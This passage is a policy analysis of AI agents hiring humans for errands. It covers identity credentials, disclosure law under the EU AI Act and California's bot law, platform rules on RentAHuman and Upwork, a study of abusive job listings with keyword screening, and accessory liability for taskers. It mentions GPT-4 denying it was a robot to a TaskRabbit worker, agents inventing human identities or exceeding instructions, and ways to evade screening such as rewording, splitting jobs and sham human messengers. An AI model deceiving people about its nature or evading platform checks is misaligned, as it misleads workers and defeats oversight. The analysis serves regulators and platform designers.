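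Passing a job along is one of five gaps that Otsuka and colleagues identify. A credential can also be valid while the agent's intent is bad, because cryptography can confirm a permission but not the reason for using it. The identity may be unreliable too, since an operator can run hundreds of copies under one credential and an attacker can take over an agent without disturbing its credentials. Specialised hardware can tie a credential to one machine, which makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it.

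The remaining two gaps are practical. The first is that companies often can't see what their agents are doing. In one survey, companies reported 82 per cent confidence in their ability to govern their agents, yet on average they monitored or secured only 47.1 per cent of them. Strict requirements may make this worse if people with legitimate agents but no suitable credentials move to services that don't ask for any. Small shops are more likely than large retailers to lack those credentials. The second gap is that nobody has established what it would cost to verify very large numbers of agents, although companies already have far more software identities than human ones, by a ratio of 144 to 1 in one analysis.

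The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started work on these problems. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity. It covers governance, how agents prove who they are, what they may do, how to keep records that nobody can later deny, and how to control prompt injection. That month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also launched an initiative to develop standards that would let different companies' agents work together. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed this work in April, the concept paper gave no guidance on implementation, and the US had no federal law on AI identity. A courier platform that wanted to check agents would have had to choose among competing commercial products with incompatible credentials.

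### If the agent takes a new number

Krook's more basic objection to punishing an agent through its identifier is that somebody can create a new instance or user account with a new identifier and commit the same crime again. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares this to a "phoenix company", whose owners abandon its debts and start again under another name.

Arbel and colleagues say they will answer the objection about "identity-switching" by criminals, but they don't return to it in their section on objections. Other parts of the article contain most of a reply. The penalty would fall on the A-corp's money and computing power, so an agent that switched companies would lose whatever the court had seized. A replacement company would cost money to register and fund, and it would need a disclosed human owner. Courts could hold owners personally liable if they used underfunded companies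 to avoid responsibility. Legitimate businesses would refuse to deal with an agent that didn't register at all.

This works for an A-corp with something to lose. Suppose an offence would bring in $500 and the authorities catch one in ten. An A-corp with $10,000 at stake faces an expected loss of $1,000, which is more than it would gain. If the company cost $100 to register and holds another $100, the expected loss is only $20. A criminal would choose the second kind of company, or move the money out of the first before a court could act.

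*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests requiring agents to have registered capital or insurance. In the example, a compulsory deposit of $10,000 would make the cheap company as risky to abandon as the rich one. An honest owner would eventually get the deposit back, but few shopkeepers could set aside that much to have a package collected. A smaller deposit would exclude fewer shopkeepers but also deter less crime.

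The disclosed owner is the stronger part of the reply, because a new number would still lead to the same person. Against deliberate crime, registration works mainly by identifying a human, so it is only as reliable as the check on that human's identity. If the agent has no reachable owner, registration depends on other people refusing to deal with the agent. But Arbel and colleagues place the duty to verify on businesses and platforms, and an unregistered agent that messages a courier directly and pays into a self-custodied wallet may never deal with anyone required to check its registration.

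## The case for disclosure

Even an unregistered agent can't avoid the person it wants to hire. Disclosure gives that person information before they agree.

The simplest argument for disclosure is consent. A courier who agrees to collect a package for "Mary Brown" might decide differently if they knew the client was a program. They may want to know who will answer the phone if the post office objects, or who owes them the fee. They also have reason to ask more questions, because people tend to assume that a client has thought about a request before making it, but when an agent hires someone, no human may have read the job description.

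Disclosure can also help after a crime. If the platform keeps a record of the disclosure, the police know from the start that they need an agent's logs, and they don't spend weeks looking for the person the agent pretended to be while the operator deletes those logs. Disclosure also makes it harder for the people an agent hires to plead ignorance, as with a courier who knew that an AI with an unnamed client wanted packages collected under five different names.

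Disclosure also costs little. Requiring a line of text excludes no honest shopkeeper, whereas a compulsory $10,000 deposit would exclude most. But the argument about ignorance can also work against disclosure, because a courier who reads that an AI is collecting returns for a shoe shop has a better excuse than one who reads nothing, even if the shop doesn't exist.

### What an agent could disclose

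An agent could disclose that it is an AI, who its principal is, what the task is for, or that other people hold related tasks. These disclosures differ greatly in how much they reveal about harm.

JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, describes someone who asks an AI agent to find out where a particular person goes every day. The agent splits this instruction into errands for different strangers. One notes when somebody leaves a certain building in the morning, another photographs an address the same person visits in the afternoon, and a third records which car is parked outside another address at night. The table shows what the third tasker would learn from each kind of disclosure.

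| What the agent discloses | What the tasker recording the car learns |
|---|---|
| It is an AI | A program posted the job, as it might for a harmless parking survey |
| Its principal | A name, which probably means nothing to a stranger |
| The purpose | That someone is tracking a person, if the agent tells the truth |
| Related tasks | That other strangers are recording the same person's movements |

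The AI label, though accurate, would hardly help the tasker. Suppose one in a thousand errands posted by humans is harmful, and two in a thousand posted by AI agents are. A tasker who refused every AI client would turn down 998 harmless errands for every two harmful ones.

The principal's name is more useful if the tasker needs to sue for the fee. As JURIST points out, an agent isn't a legal person, so the contract must be with someone else, such as the developer, the account holder or the platform. But some principals have good reasons for privacy. A woman who has left a violent partner may not want every courier to know her name, and a credential like the A-corp's would keep it from them.

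A truthful statement of purpose would give the tasker most of the information they need, but a stalker has an obvious reason to lie about it. Related tasks are harder to explain away, but a full list of them would reveal the victim's routine to three strangers. It would be safer to disclose only that the job is one of three concerning the same person. A platform could produce that notice if it hosted all three jobs, but if the agent used three platforms, only the agent would know the jobs were related. None of the laws discussed below requires this kind of disclosure.

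### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the provider of an AI system intended to interact directly with people must design it so that they learn, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The provider is the person or organization that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. If a shopkeeper subscribes to a commercial agent, the company that sells it has this duty. A shopkeeper who had the agent built for the shop's own use would be the provider.

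Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent must disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider can't predict whether the agent will interact with people, it must build and instruct the agent to identify itself whenever such interaction is reasonably likely. The duty to disclose whom the agent is acting for has a weaker legal basis, because the guidelines are not binding and Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act mentions only telling people that they are dealing with an AI. A provider could argue in court that the Commission had added a duty the legislators never enacted.

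An agent that posts a job through someone else's platform is probably covered. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an interaction must be two-way, but the AI can start it, and one message and one reply are enough. An agent that posts an errand, answers the courier's questions and confirms delivery meets that description. The guidelines exclude messages between machines only if the output isn't intended to reach a person, and a job advert clearly is. A listing that nobody can reply to would be a harder case.

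The notice also has to be easy to see. A clause in the platform's terms of use would not be enough, nor would a general statement that services on the website use AI. The agent must also say that it is an AI whenever somebody asks, which GPT-4 failed to do when the TaskRabbit worker asked whether it was a robot.

An exception applies if the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. The European Commission would limit this to cases in which an average member of the likely audience has almost no doubt. A coding assistant available only to professional developers can qualify. A hiring agent on TaskRabbit clearly couldn't, because clients there are normally human. The provider of an agent on RentAHuman would have a better argument, since the site advertises that AI agents hire people there, but the exception would probably not apply there either. The site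 is open to the general public, some posters have carried the wrong label, and people who know that agents use the site may still not recognise one.

#### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, including to systems already on the market. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), delayed only one of Article 50's duties. It gave providers of existing systems that generate text, images, audio or video until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output. It did not delay the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

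The Omnibus also changed who enforces the rules. The AI Office, part of the Commission, is now solely responsible for most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. It is also responsible for AI built into the largest online platforms. A national authority would normally deal with a start-up whose agent runs on another company's model.

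Another delay may matter more to taskers. The AI Act will require users of certain high-risk AI systems to tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. This duty would fall on the client as well as the company that sold the software. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment among the high-risk fields whose rules the Omnibus postponed from August 2026 to December 2027. Even then, a general assistant that chooses a courier may not count as high-risk, because the classification depends largely on what its provider intended it for.

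If an agent doesn't disclose that it is an AI, its provider can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000. The hiring platform would not be fined merely for displaying the job, although the European Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve AI labels. An ordinary user of the agent isn't liable under Article 50(1) either.

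### California's bot law

California's SB 1001, passed in 2018 and in force since July 2019, places the duty on the person who uses the bot. It bans using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. The ban applies only if the deception is meant to encourage a purchase or sale of goods or services in a commercial transaction, or to influence a vote. A person who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable under this law.

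Hiring a freelance tasker probably meets the law's commercial-transaction test, because the tasker is selling a service and the agent is encouraging that sale. The words "purchase or sale" cover bots that buy as well as bots that sell, although the obvious target was bots that sell things to consumers. Taking on an employee is less clearly a commercial transaction, and an unpaid favour would normally fall outside the law.

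The other conditions exclude more cases. If the agent hides that it is a bot but describes the job accurately, its user has probably not deceived the courier about the content of the message. If the agent invents a human identity on its own initiative, the user may not have intended to mislead anyone. The law also defines a bot as an account whose activity is entirely or almost entirely automated, so a shopkeeper who shares a login with the agent and often uses it personally could argue that the account is not a bot.

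The law places no duty on online platforms and contains no penalty of its own. Public prosecutors would have to rely on California's unfair competition law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. That might deter someone who makes thousands of deceptive hires, if prosecutors can find and count them.

### Laws about work and consumers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires digital labour platforms to tell people about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about their work, such as how an app allocates jobs or why it might close an account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The requirement covers the platform's own software. The platform doesn't have to disclose whether the client, which the directive calls the recipient of the service, is a human or an AI.

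The directive applies only to platforms that organise the work and use automated monitoring or decision-making, so a hiring site that only lists jobs is outside it. If the directive applies and the platform hides its own automated systems, data-protection authorities can impose fines up to the ceiling in EU privacy law, €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. These fines would not cover non-disclosure by an AI client.

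In the United States, newer state laws mostly protect employees or consumers, and a freelance tasker is usually neither. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify employees when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. Utah's 2025 amendments require a business to disclose that it is using generative AI if a person clearly asks during a consumer transaction. A 2025 Maine law prohibits using chatbots in trade with consumers in a way that could make a reasonable person think they are talking to a human. The Utah and Maine laws normally protect the buyer, but a tasker is the seller.

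California's privacy regulations come closest to covering an AI client. From January 2027, businesses subject to the state's privacy law must give notice before they use automated technology to make certain significant decisions about people, including decisions on hiring independent contractors. A large retailer could owe this notice if its agent used personal data to choose among couriers without real human involvement. A corner shop would usually be too small for the law to apply. An agent that gave the job to the first person to accept might not be making such a decision.

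| Rule | Does it cover an agent that posts through another company's platform? | Who could be fined if the agent stays silent? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Probably, if the agent can respond to taskers | The agent's provider |
| California SB 1001 | Yes, if its user intends the required deception | The user |
| EU Platform Work Directive | No | Nobody |
| Illinois employment law | Only if the client is an employer using AI in a covered decision | The employer |
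| California privacy regulations, from 2027 | Only if a covered business uses the agent to choose whom to hire | The business |
| Utah and Maine consumer laws | Probably not | Probably nobody |

### Silence, lies and human messengers

Article 50(1) is the broadest of these duties, but an agent could still stay silent. The tasker can't tell an unlabelled agent from a human client, and silence becomes more misleading as more agents comply. Suppose half the clients on a platform are agents. Without labels, there is a 50 per cent chance that any given client is an AI. If 80 per cent of the agents start labelling themselves, the chance that an unlabelled client is an AI falls to about 17 per cent. At 98 per cent compliance, it is about 2 per cent, so the few agents that break the rule benefit from the trust created by the others.

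Investigators would need evidence from outside the conversation to detect an AI system that fails to disclose that it is an AI. A platform could compare its labels with its records of which accounts connect through software, although people also use software to post jobs. Regulators could pose as taskers and then ask the client's provider for its logs. They would also have to check whether an exception applies, because Article 50(1) exempts systems that the law authorises for investigating crime, such as an AI agent working undercover for the police.

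A false answer leaves better evidence. If a courier asks whether the client is human and the agent says yes, the courier can save the message. An investigator still has to prove that an AI wrote it, which may require records from the provider or platform. Regulators can also run tests before anyone is harmed. They can set up a commercial agent as a client, ask it the same question hundreds of times and count the false answers. They should repeat the test with the user telling the agent to pretend to be human, because a safeguard that users can turn off does little to inform the courier.

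This kind of test can't cover an agent that somebody assembled privately from free components. The European Commission takes the view that the duty doesn't apply to the supplier of a component that isn't itself an AI system. The person who assembled the agent may well be its provider, but a fine is of little use if nobody can identify them.

Disclosure is harder still to require when a human passes the instruction on. The European Commission excludes from Article 50(1) AI output that reaches someone through another person, as well as messages that a human, acting as the main contact, has properly reviewed and sent. In the surveillance example, the agent could hire one person to contact the other three taskers. The agent would have to identify itself to that messenger, but Article 50(1) would not require the messenger to tell anyone else. SB 1001 probably wouldn't apply either, because a human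 would be operating the account.

The guidelines say that the mere possibility of human review must not be used to avoid the duty. To apply this rule to a sham messenger, investigators would need to show that the person wasn't really reviewing or sending anything, perhaps because replies arrived within seconds at all hours. If the messenger actually reads and sends each message, there may be no violation to detect. The agent has to pay the messenger and runs the risk that the messenger, who sees all three errands, works out what they are for.

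There seem to be no published enforcement cases, under either Article 50(1) or SB 1001, against an agent that hid that it was an AI while hiring someone. This proves little about Article 50(1) so far. The European Commission (2026) announced that its enforcement powers and those of national authorities would begin only on 2 August. The Omnibus gives the AI Office up to four months to say whether it will act on a national authority's request, so even a request made that day could have waited until December for an answer. The AI Office must publish its decisions on violations, with the names of the parties and any penalties, which should make later cases easier to find. The lack of visible cases under SB 1001 is more discouraging because that law has been in force for more than seven years.

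Taskers can complain to the authorities under the AI Act, but a tasker who never suspects that the client is an AI has no reason to. The hiring platform is better placed to notice because it can see how an account connects and what other jobs the account has posted, though Article 50(1) does not require it to look.

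## The case for platform rules

A hiring platform has the text of the job, the client's account, the list of applicants and often the payment before anyone carries out the task. No one else involved has this much information, since a bank sees only the payments and a tasker sees only one advert.

The platform can also act on what it knows by holding a listing for review, questioning the client, limiting how many people the client approaches, or keeping the fee in escrow. A cap of ten requests, as in the earlier example, leaves an agent an 18 per cent chance of finding a willing tasker. If reviewers also stopped half of all harmful listings before anyone saw them, that chance would fall to 9 per cent. As with the payment checks, this assumes that the agent can't open another account.

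Platforms can also write rules faster than legislators. Upwork, a large marketplace for freelance work, introduced terms for AI agents on 30 June 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. By contrast, the US rules on stablecoin issuers were still unfinished more than a year after Congress passed the law requiring them.

### RentAHuman

Alexander Liteplo, a cryptocurrency engineer, launched RentAHuman at the start of February 2026. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* reports that he built it by "vibe coding", with several AI agents writing and revising the code until it worked.

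An agent can connect to RentAHuman through an API, which lets any program send requests to the site, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving AI models access to outside tools. According to the setup guide for RentAHuman's MCP software, a new agent can either register itself or use a pairing code that links it to a human operator. The agent receives an identity derived from a cryptographic key, and the same software can create more identities.

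The client then sets the task, place, budget and required proof. People apply, and the client or its agent chooses one. The money stays in escrow until the client approves the proof. In *I applied to work for an AI*, a Hindustan Times reporter had to connect a cryptocurrency wallet in February to receive any pay. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, a profile of the interface, lists cards and the stablecoin USDC as ways to fund the escrow. It also lists controls on how much an agent may spend. The choice between cards and USDC affects how easily anyone can trace the client.

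On its homepage in December 2026, RentAHuman told clients to check a worker's "profile verification" but described no equivalent check on clients. The verification may not prove much. When the Hindustan Times reporter signed up, verified status cost $9.99 a month and came with a blue tick and a higher place in the listings. The company also invited clients to "post anything" and described no screening of jobs. The homepage is an advertisement, though, and the company may do checks that it doesn't mention there.

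The site's user numbers are self-reported. It reported about 164,000 people for hire soon after launch, when only 81 agents were posting jobs. By July it claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, and in December more than 787,000 profiles. Profiles are free to create, so the number of jobs is a better guide to activity. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 980 listings in a search of the site on 31 May, many of which the clients had already cancelled.

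### Rules on other platforms

Upwork has the most detailed terms for agent clients. They cover an invitation-only test in which users connect outside AI agents through MCP. An agent can search jobs and read profiles freely. It can also draft a job post, proposal or message, but the user must confirm it before it goes out. For anything involving a contract or money, the user must log in to Upwork and authorise it personally. Messages that other users will see must carry a label saying an AI agent created them, and the user is responsible for everything the agent does.

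Under these terms, a shopkeeper's agent could draft a request to collect a package, but it couldn't hire or pay the courier until the shopkeeper confirmed the request. The shopkeeper would then have a chance to notice if the agent had added a forged authorisation to the job. This protection depends on the shopkeeper reading what they confirm, and they are less likely to read the fortieth request of the afternoon than the first. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, recommends experiments that plant errors and measure whether supervisors catch them, including when they are tired or overseeing several agents at once. Confirmation also wouldn't stop a criminal from using an agent this way, because the criminal would approve the request.

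The terms also cover only agents that connect through the official route. An agent that uses the ordinary website with its principal's password would avoid the confirmation steps unless Upwork detected it. Its writing style wouldn't reveal it, because Upwork's own assistant, Uma, already writes job posts for human clients, according to Eurofound's *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global ToS*.

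The *Acceptable Use Policy* of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, bans bots from completing tasks but has no general ban on software that posts them. Its rules on the tasks themselves are stricter. Clients may not ask for workers' personal information, require them to register at another website, or post tasks for third parties without written consent. The consent rule would apply to a start-up that posts jobs for thousands of shopkeepers, but probably not to a shopkeeper's own agent. The registration rule would have prohibited the job in the GPT-4 test, which was to open an account at 2Captcha. In YeckehZaare's sample of tasks from RentAHuman, 31 per cent of the 779 genuine ones included a request for something that identified the worker.

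Amazon closed Mechanical Turk to new customers on 30 July 2026, so a new agent client couldn't use it anyway. In *Our Community Standards*, Fiverr welcomes AI tools that help freelancers work faster, but that doesn't settle whether software may be the client. Neither TaskRabbit nor Prolific, which recruits research participants, seems to have published specific rules for agent clients. rentme, a competitor that hasn't launched yet, advertises that agents can't use TaskRabbit, Fiverr or Upwork because of their CAPTCHAs, account reviews and lack of an interface for software. Upwork's test contradicts part of that claim, and in the GPT-4 test, a borrowed login and some human help were enough to use TaskRabbit.

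### The first measurements

The best evidence on what agent clients ask for comes from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026). On 20 February 2026, the two independent researchers downloaded the 303 public listings that RentAHuman's interface returned, which clients had posted over about two weeks. The site gives each account an identifier that depends on how it connects. Clients had posted 204 of the listings through the website and 99 (32.7 per cent) through programmatic channels, with 52 through the API and 47 through MCP.

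The site also has a field for client type, which read "human" for 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from programmatic channels. By the end of May, some clients were labeled as agents or bots, and YeckehZaare counted 71 RentAHuman tasks from these clients. But users or the platform had supplied the labels, and nobody had verified them.

Posting through a programmatic channel doesn't prove that an AI agent acted on its own. A shopkeeper can write twenty job adverts and post them with a short script, or ask an AI model to post one job and approve every word. Mehta and Deshkumar looked for further signs of automation. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. Some clients reused near-identical adverts, and one system gave workers an address for their results that works only on the sender's own computer. These signs are good evidence that software posted the jobs, but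 not of who decided what to ask for. Conversely, an agent that operates a web browser would count as a human using the website. The 99 listings are therefore a minimum for automated posting, as Mehta and Deshkumar say, but the number posted by autonomous agents could be higher or lower.

The two researchers separately read every listing and decided whether it was relevant to security. They disagreed on 24. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. They discussed the disagreements and counted a listing as harmless if they still couldn't agree. They then sorted the suspicious listings into six classes, with an agreement of 0.81.

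| Class | Listings | Median pay per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email and phone accounts for someone else |
| Identity proxy | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews as another person |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account, with places for 500 people |
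| Help with one-time passcodes | 1 | $60 | Assisting with a login code |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

The $25 median price that Mehta and Deshkumar report for these services in their summary is the median for all the listings, including harmless ones. It excludes two joke listings priced at about a million dollars each. In four of the six classes, the median was $13 or less.

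Some of the labels are debatable. The listings labelled suspicious include a request from an account called "Clawdia" for someone to bring a cold soft drink to a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30, and another for photographs of a glacier with the location data intact. Mehta and Deshkumar were reasonably interested in how such a service could be misused, but a moderator would have little reason to remove either job. It is harder to think of an innocent explanation for the advert seeking someone to impersonate a software engineer with "discretion and confidentiality at all times".

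### Seven screening rules

Mehta and Deshkumar then tested whether simple screening would have caught the abuse by applying seven rules to the same 303 listings. Five rules covered requests to create accounts, shared passwords, login codes, impersonation or confidentiality, and paid social media follows. The sixth, for contact or payment outside the platform, flagged 18 listings. The seventh, for listings that offered many places at low pay, flagged 35. Together, the rules flagged 52 listings, of which the researchers classed 51 as abusive and one as harmless.

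This result looks better than it is, because Mehta and Deshkumar had already read every listing the rules needed to catch when they wrote the rules. They present writing the rules after labelling as a protection against circularity. That order kept the rules from influencing the original labels, but it didn't make the score a fair test. Three of the rules flagged exactly as many listings as the matching class contained: eight for account creation, five for social media follows and one for login codes. The final labels weren't completely independent of the rules either, because the researchers re-examined two borderline listings that the rules had caught and added them to the abuse count.

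The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The six classes sum to 35, but two listings belonged to two classes each, so there may be only 33 different listings in them. That leaves at least 16 of the 51 abusive listings without a class, which Mehta and Deshkumar don't explain. Abuse made up about 11 per cent of the sample if the count is 33, or 17 per cent if it is 51. The total number of applications is 50,953 in the text but 29,953 in the table. The text also gives the share of listings at least partly filled as 97.4 per cent, apparently by dividing 295 filled places by 303 listings, although the share of places filled is 0.8 per cent in the table. These errors don't directly affect the screening result, but they are a reason to check the data before a platform relies on it.

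Keyword rules had less encouraging results in YeckehZaare's study. It looked at what proof a job demands, not whether the job is abusive, but its human coders worked without seeing what the rules had matched. The rules found only 10.4 per cent of the tasks that the coders finally marked as asking for proof of identity. They also matched 169 tasks as asking for proof of location, but the coders rejected 120 of those. Advert writers can ask for the same thing in many ways, even when they aren't trying to hide it.

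Mehta and Deshkumar admit that a careful client could evade their rules by rewording a request, keeping the conversation on the platform, or splitting a large job into several small ones. They call the rules a minimum, which is still worth having. At the time of the study, adverts seeking up to a hundred new accounts with shared passwords stayed up unchallenged. A rule that stops only careless clients would have stopped those adverts, and a moderator could have cleared the one false alarm in a few minutes.

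### Four layers of defence

Screening is one of four layers that Mehta and Deshkumar propose. They would also control the programming interface, give workers better information, and put limits in the agent's own software.

| Layer | Main proposals | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Programming interface | Limit posts per agent or key; require human approval for risky jobs | One client can hold several keys |
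| Screening of jobs | Use the seven rules, then trained classifiers | Rewording and splitting |
| Information for workers | Show who posted the job and how; warn about risky categories; lock the escrow | Some workers will accept anyway |
| Agent's software | Require human approval before the agent posts in high-risk categories | An owner can remove the restriction |

The escrow lock addresses a problem that one of the researchers experienced. He applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed the page and submitted a screenshot, but the client never accepted his application or paid him. The client got the work without hiring anyone. The same may have happened with other listings, because 35 of the 37 marked "completed" showed no filled places, though clients may simply not have updated the record.

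This is a problem for the gatekeeping argument as well as for workers. Escrow lets a platform stop a payment only if people are hired before they do the task. If they do it as part of their application, the platform has no payment to stop. Mehta and Deshkumar would prevent clients from cancelling payment after the application stage. A platform could also ban any job that asks for the finished work in the application, which would be easier to enforce because the request normally appears in the advert.

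Some agent software already has the kind of limits described in the last row. Sazabi, a company whose agent can connect to RentAHuman, lets users make that connection read-only or switch individual tools on and off. An honest shopkeeper could let the agent look for couriers but not pay them. This would help if the agent exceeded its instructions or an attacker hijacked it, as long as neither could change the setting.

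### A job that looks harmless alone

A keyword rule would find nothing to flag in the request to phone a library and confirm its opening hours. Mehta and Deshkumar counted it as reconnaissance because it was one of seven similar jobs from the same automated system, which collected the answers without any apparent human review. A directory service might post the same seven jobs to keep its listings accurate. Even a moderator who saw all seven adverts would know only that someone was willing to pay for the information.

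*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* concludes that filters must be able to reason about combinations of steps that look harmless separately. A platform has some of the data needed for this. It can compare jobs that mention the same person or address, look for accounts that share a payment card, and check where clients want the results sent. The library system used two API keys, and a clue such as a shared destination for the answers could connect them.

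In the earlier example, a stalker's agent splits the surveillance of one person into three errands. If all three jobs appear on one platform, software could flag that they involve the same person. A moderator could then hold the jobs and ask the client for an explanation. A lawyer's agent looking for someone who must receive court papers might produce a similar pattern, but a lawyer could usually name the case. The stalker could invent one, so the moderator would need to check it with the court or the law firm. Moderators could do this for a few suspicious sets of jobs but not for every errand.

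The number of suspicious sets depends on how common abuse is. Suppose a filter catches 90 per cent of harmful jobs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. If 17 per cent of jobs are harmful, as in Mehta and Deshkumar's higher count, about 95 per cent of its flags will be correct. If only one job in a thousand is harmful, as in the earlier example, about 8 per cent of its flags will be correct, and moderators will have to clear eleven harmless jobs for every harmful one they stop. As a platform gets better at keeping criminals away, its moderators therefore spend a larger share of their time on harmless jobs.

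Taskers can add information that no filter has. Someone sent to photograph an address may discover that it is a women's refuge. Amazon Mechanical Turk shows workers a link for reporting a task. An agent marketplace could do the same and pay taskers who stop for a good reason. Without that payment, a tasker who reports the job loses the fee and the cost of the trip.

These rules don't help much if the agent posts each job on a different platform. To recognise the pattern, the platforms would have to share data about jobs, including names and addresses. That would create a large record of where people go and what they pay strangers to do, which might help a stalker more than the three errands would.

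### Moving to another platform

If RentAHuman bans a self-registered agent, the person running it can create another identity on the platform with the same software. The ban is harder to evade if it also covers the linked operator or the payment card.

The alternatives to RentAHuman were small in 2026. On 31 May, YeckehZaare found one listing on Human Pages, a competing marketplace, and none on another called GoHireHumans. In August, Human Pages showed no open jobs and GoHireHumans showed four. A client that moved to either site might wait a long time for a tasker, although a shortage of listings doesn't prove that few people are willing to work. RentHuman, another competitor, offers agents access to Russian-speaking workers and takes payment in a dollar stablecoin.

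Competition may also weaken the rules. RentHuman adds a 20 per cent fee to the worker's pay, so it loses revenue when it turns away a job. Human Pages limits agents on its "PRO" tier to 15 job offers a day, but an agent can bypass the limit by paying $0.25 per offer. A hundred offers would cost $25. The fee discourages spam but would not deter a client who badly needs one helper.

Platforms could share a list of banned clients. A client banned by one platform in error could then lose access to all of them, so the list would need an appeal process like the one Upwork has for suspended accounts. It would also need to identify clients by something that stays the same when they open a new account. A bank card or a registered owner would work better than an agent's key, but a platform that lets agents register themselves and pay in stablecoins may have neither. Upwork can at least ban the person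 who logs in to authorise payments, unless that person is using a verified account bought from someone else.

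## The case for liability of the person who does the task

A client banned under one name can come back under another, but a person still has to do the task, such as mailing a parcel. That person usually has a fixed address and a payment account in their own name, and normally lives where a court can summon them. They can also refuse the job. This is true whatever the AI is, whoever built it, and whether or not anyone registered it.

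Supporters can add that this liability already exists. Courts have dealt with hired helpers for centuries, while registration needs new credentials and disclosure needs software that supports it. Liability also applies when an agent bypasses the platforms by messaging someone directly and paying them from a self-custodied wallet.

The threat of a charge can also help investigators find the principal. Krook observes that when the user is anonymous, the tasker may be the only human anyone can identify. The tasker's messages may show whether the agent was following orders. In one of his examples, the agent tells the tasker that its human asked for one thing but it has decided to ask for another. A tasker who hopes for a lighter sentence has a reason to hand over such a message.

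### One fraud and three taskers

In a parcel-forwarding fraud, a criminal buys goods with stolen card details and has them delivered to a helper, who sends them on. The shop's records lead to the helper's address. Suppose a fraudster tells an AI agent to run such a scheme with phones worth $800 each, and the agent hires three people.

Kim receives the phones at her flat for $30 each. The agent has told her the cards belong to strangers. Sam collects the phones from Kim, repacks them and writes new labels for $25 each. He has noticed a dozen different names on the old labels and thinks there is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the phones are stolen, but he doesn't ask. Ines takes a sealed box to the post office for $15. The advert said the box came from an online shop, and nothing about the job seems odd to her.

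So Kim knows, Sam suspects, and Ines has no reason to suspect anything. All three help to move the same phone.

### What the prosecution has to prove

Most serious crimes require an act and a mental element, such as intent or knowledge. The fraudster meets both requirements. Someone who only helps can still be guilty as an *accessory*. In *R v Jogee*, Hughes and Toulson (2016) explained for the UK Supreme Court that English law treats an accessory as guilty of the same offence as the person who commits it, even if the accessory was nowhere near the scene. The US federal statute on aiding and abetting has the same effect.

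The act can be almost any kind of help or encouragement. The prosecution doesn't have to show that the help changed the outcome, so Kim can't defend herself by saying that the agent would have asked someone else. It also doesn't have to show an agreement. This helps the prosecution when the tasker has dealt only with software, because a conspiracy requires an agreement between people.

The mental part is harder to prove. An accessory must intend to help and must know the facts that make the conduct criminal, but needn't realise that it is a crime. The usual authority is Goddard (1950), in *Johnson v Youden*, where Lord Goddard called these facts the "essential matters" of the offence. A builder had sold a house for £250 more than a price regulation allowed, and a firm of solicitors handled the sale. The court held that two of the partners had not aided the offence, because they knew nothing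 about the extra £250. If Kim knows about the cards, it doesn't help her that she thought forwarding parcels was legal.

A person can be liable for assisting a crime without knowing every detail of it. Hughes and Toulson discuss Maxwell, who guided a carload of men to a country inn for a terrorist group. He knew that they planned a violent attack but not that they would use a bomb, and that was enough to convict him. But a vague sense that something illegal is going on is not enough, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Interactive key cases*. If Sam was sure that the boxes contained untaxed cigarettes, he would have a good defence to a charge of assisting card fraud.

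The charge also depends on when Kim gets involved. She assists the fraud if she offers her address before the agent places the orders. If she gets involved only after the phones have arrived, prosecutors would normally charge her with handling stolen goods or money laundering instead.

Splitting the work limits what each tasker can be guilty of. *Regina v Griffiths and Others* (1965) concerned several farmers who had each made arrangements with the same man. Prosecutors charged them all with a single conspiracy, but there was no evidence that any farmer knew about the man's dealings with the others, and the appeal court quashed the convictions. People are part of the same conspiracy only if they join the same agreement. To hold Kim responsible for a hundred stolen phones when she had handled four, a prosecutor would need evidence that she knew about the larger scheme.

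### How a tasker can be guilty when the AI can't be

An AI agent isn't a legal person and can't have a guilty mind in law. This doesn't protect Kim, because the crime she assists is the fraudster's. The fraudster merely hired her through the agent, as they might have done by telephone. The police don't have to catch the fraudster first, provided the evidence shows that somebody committed the fraud.

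In other cases, the tasker commits the whole crime personally. A tasker who deliberately smashes a shop window because an agent paid them to is guilty of criminal damage, just as they would be if a person had suggested it or nobody had.

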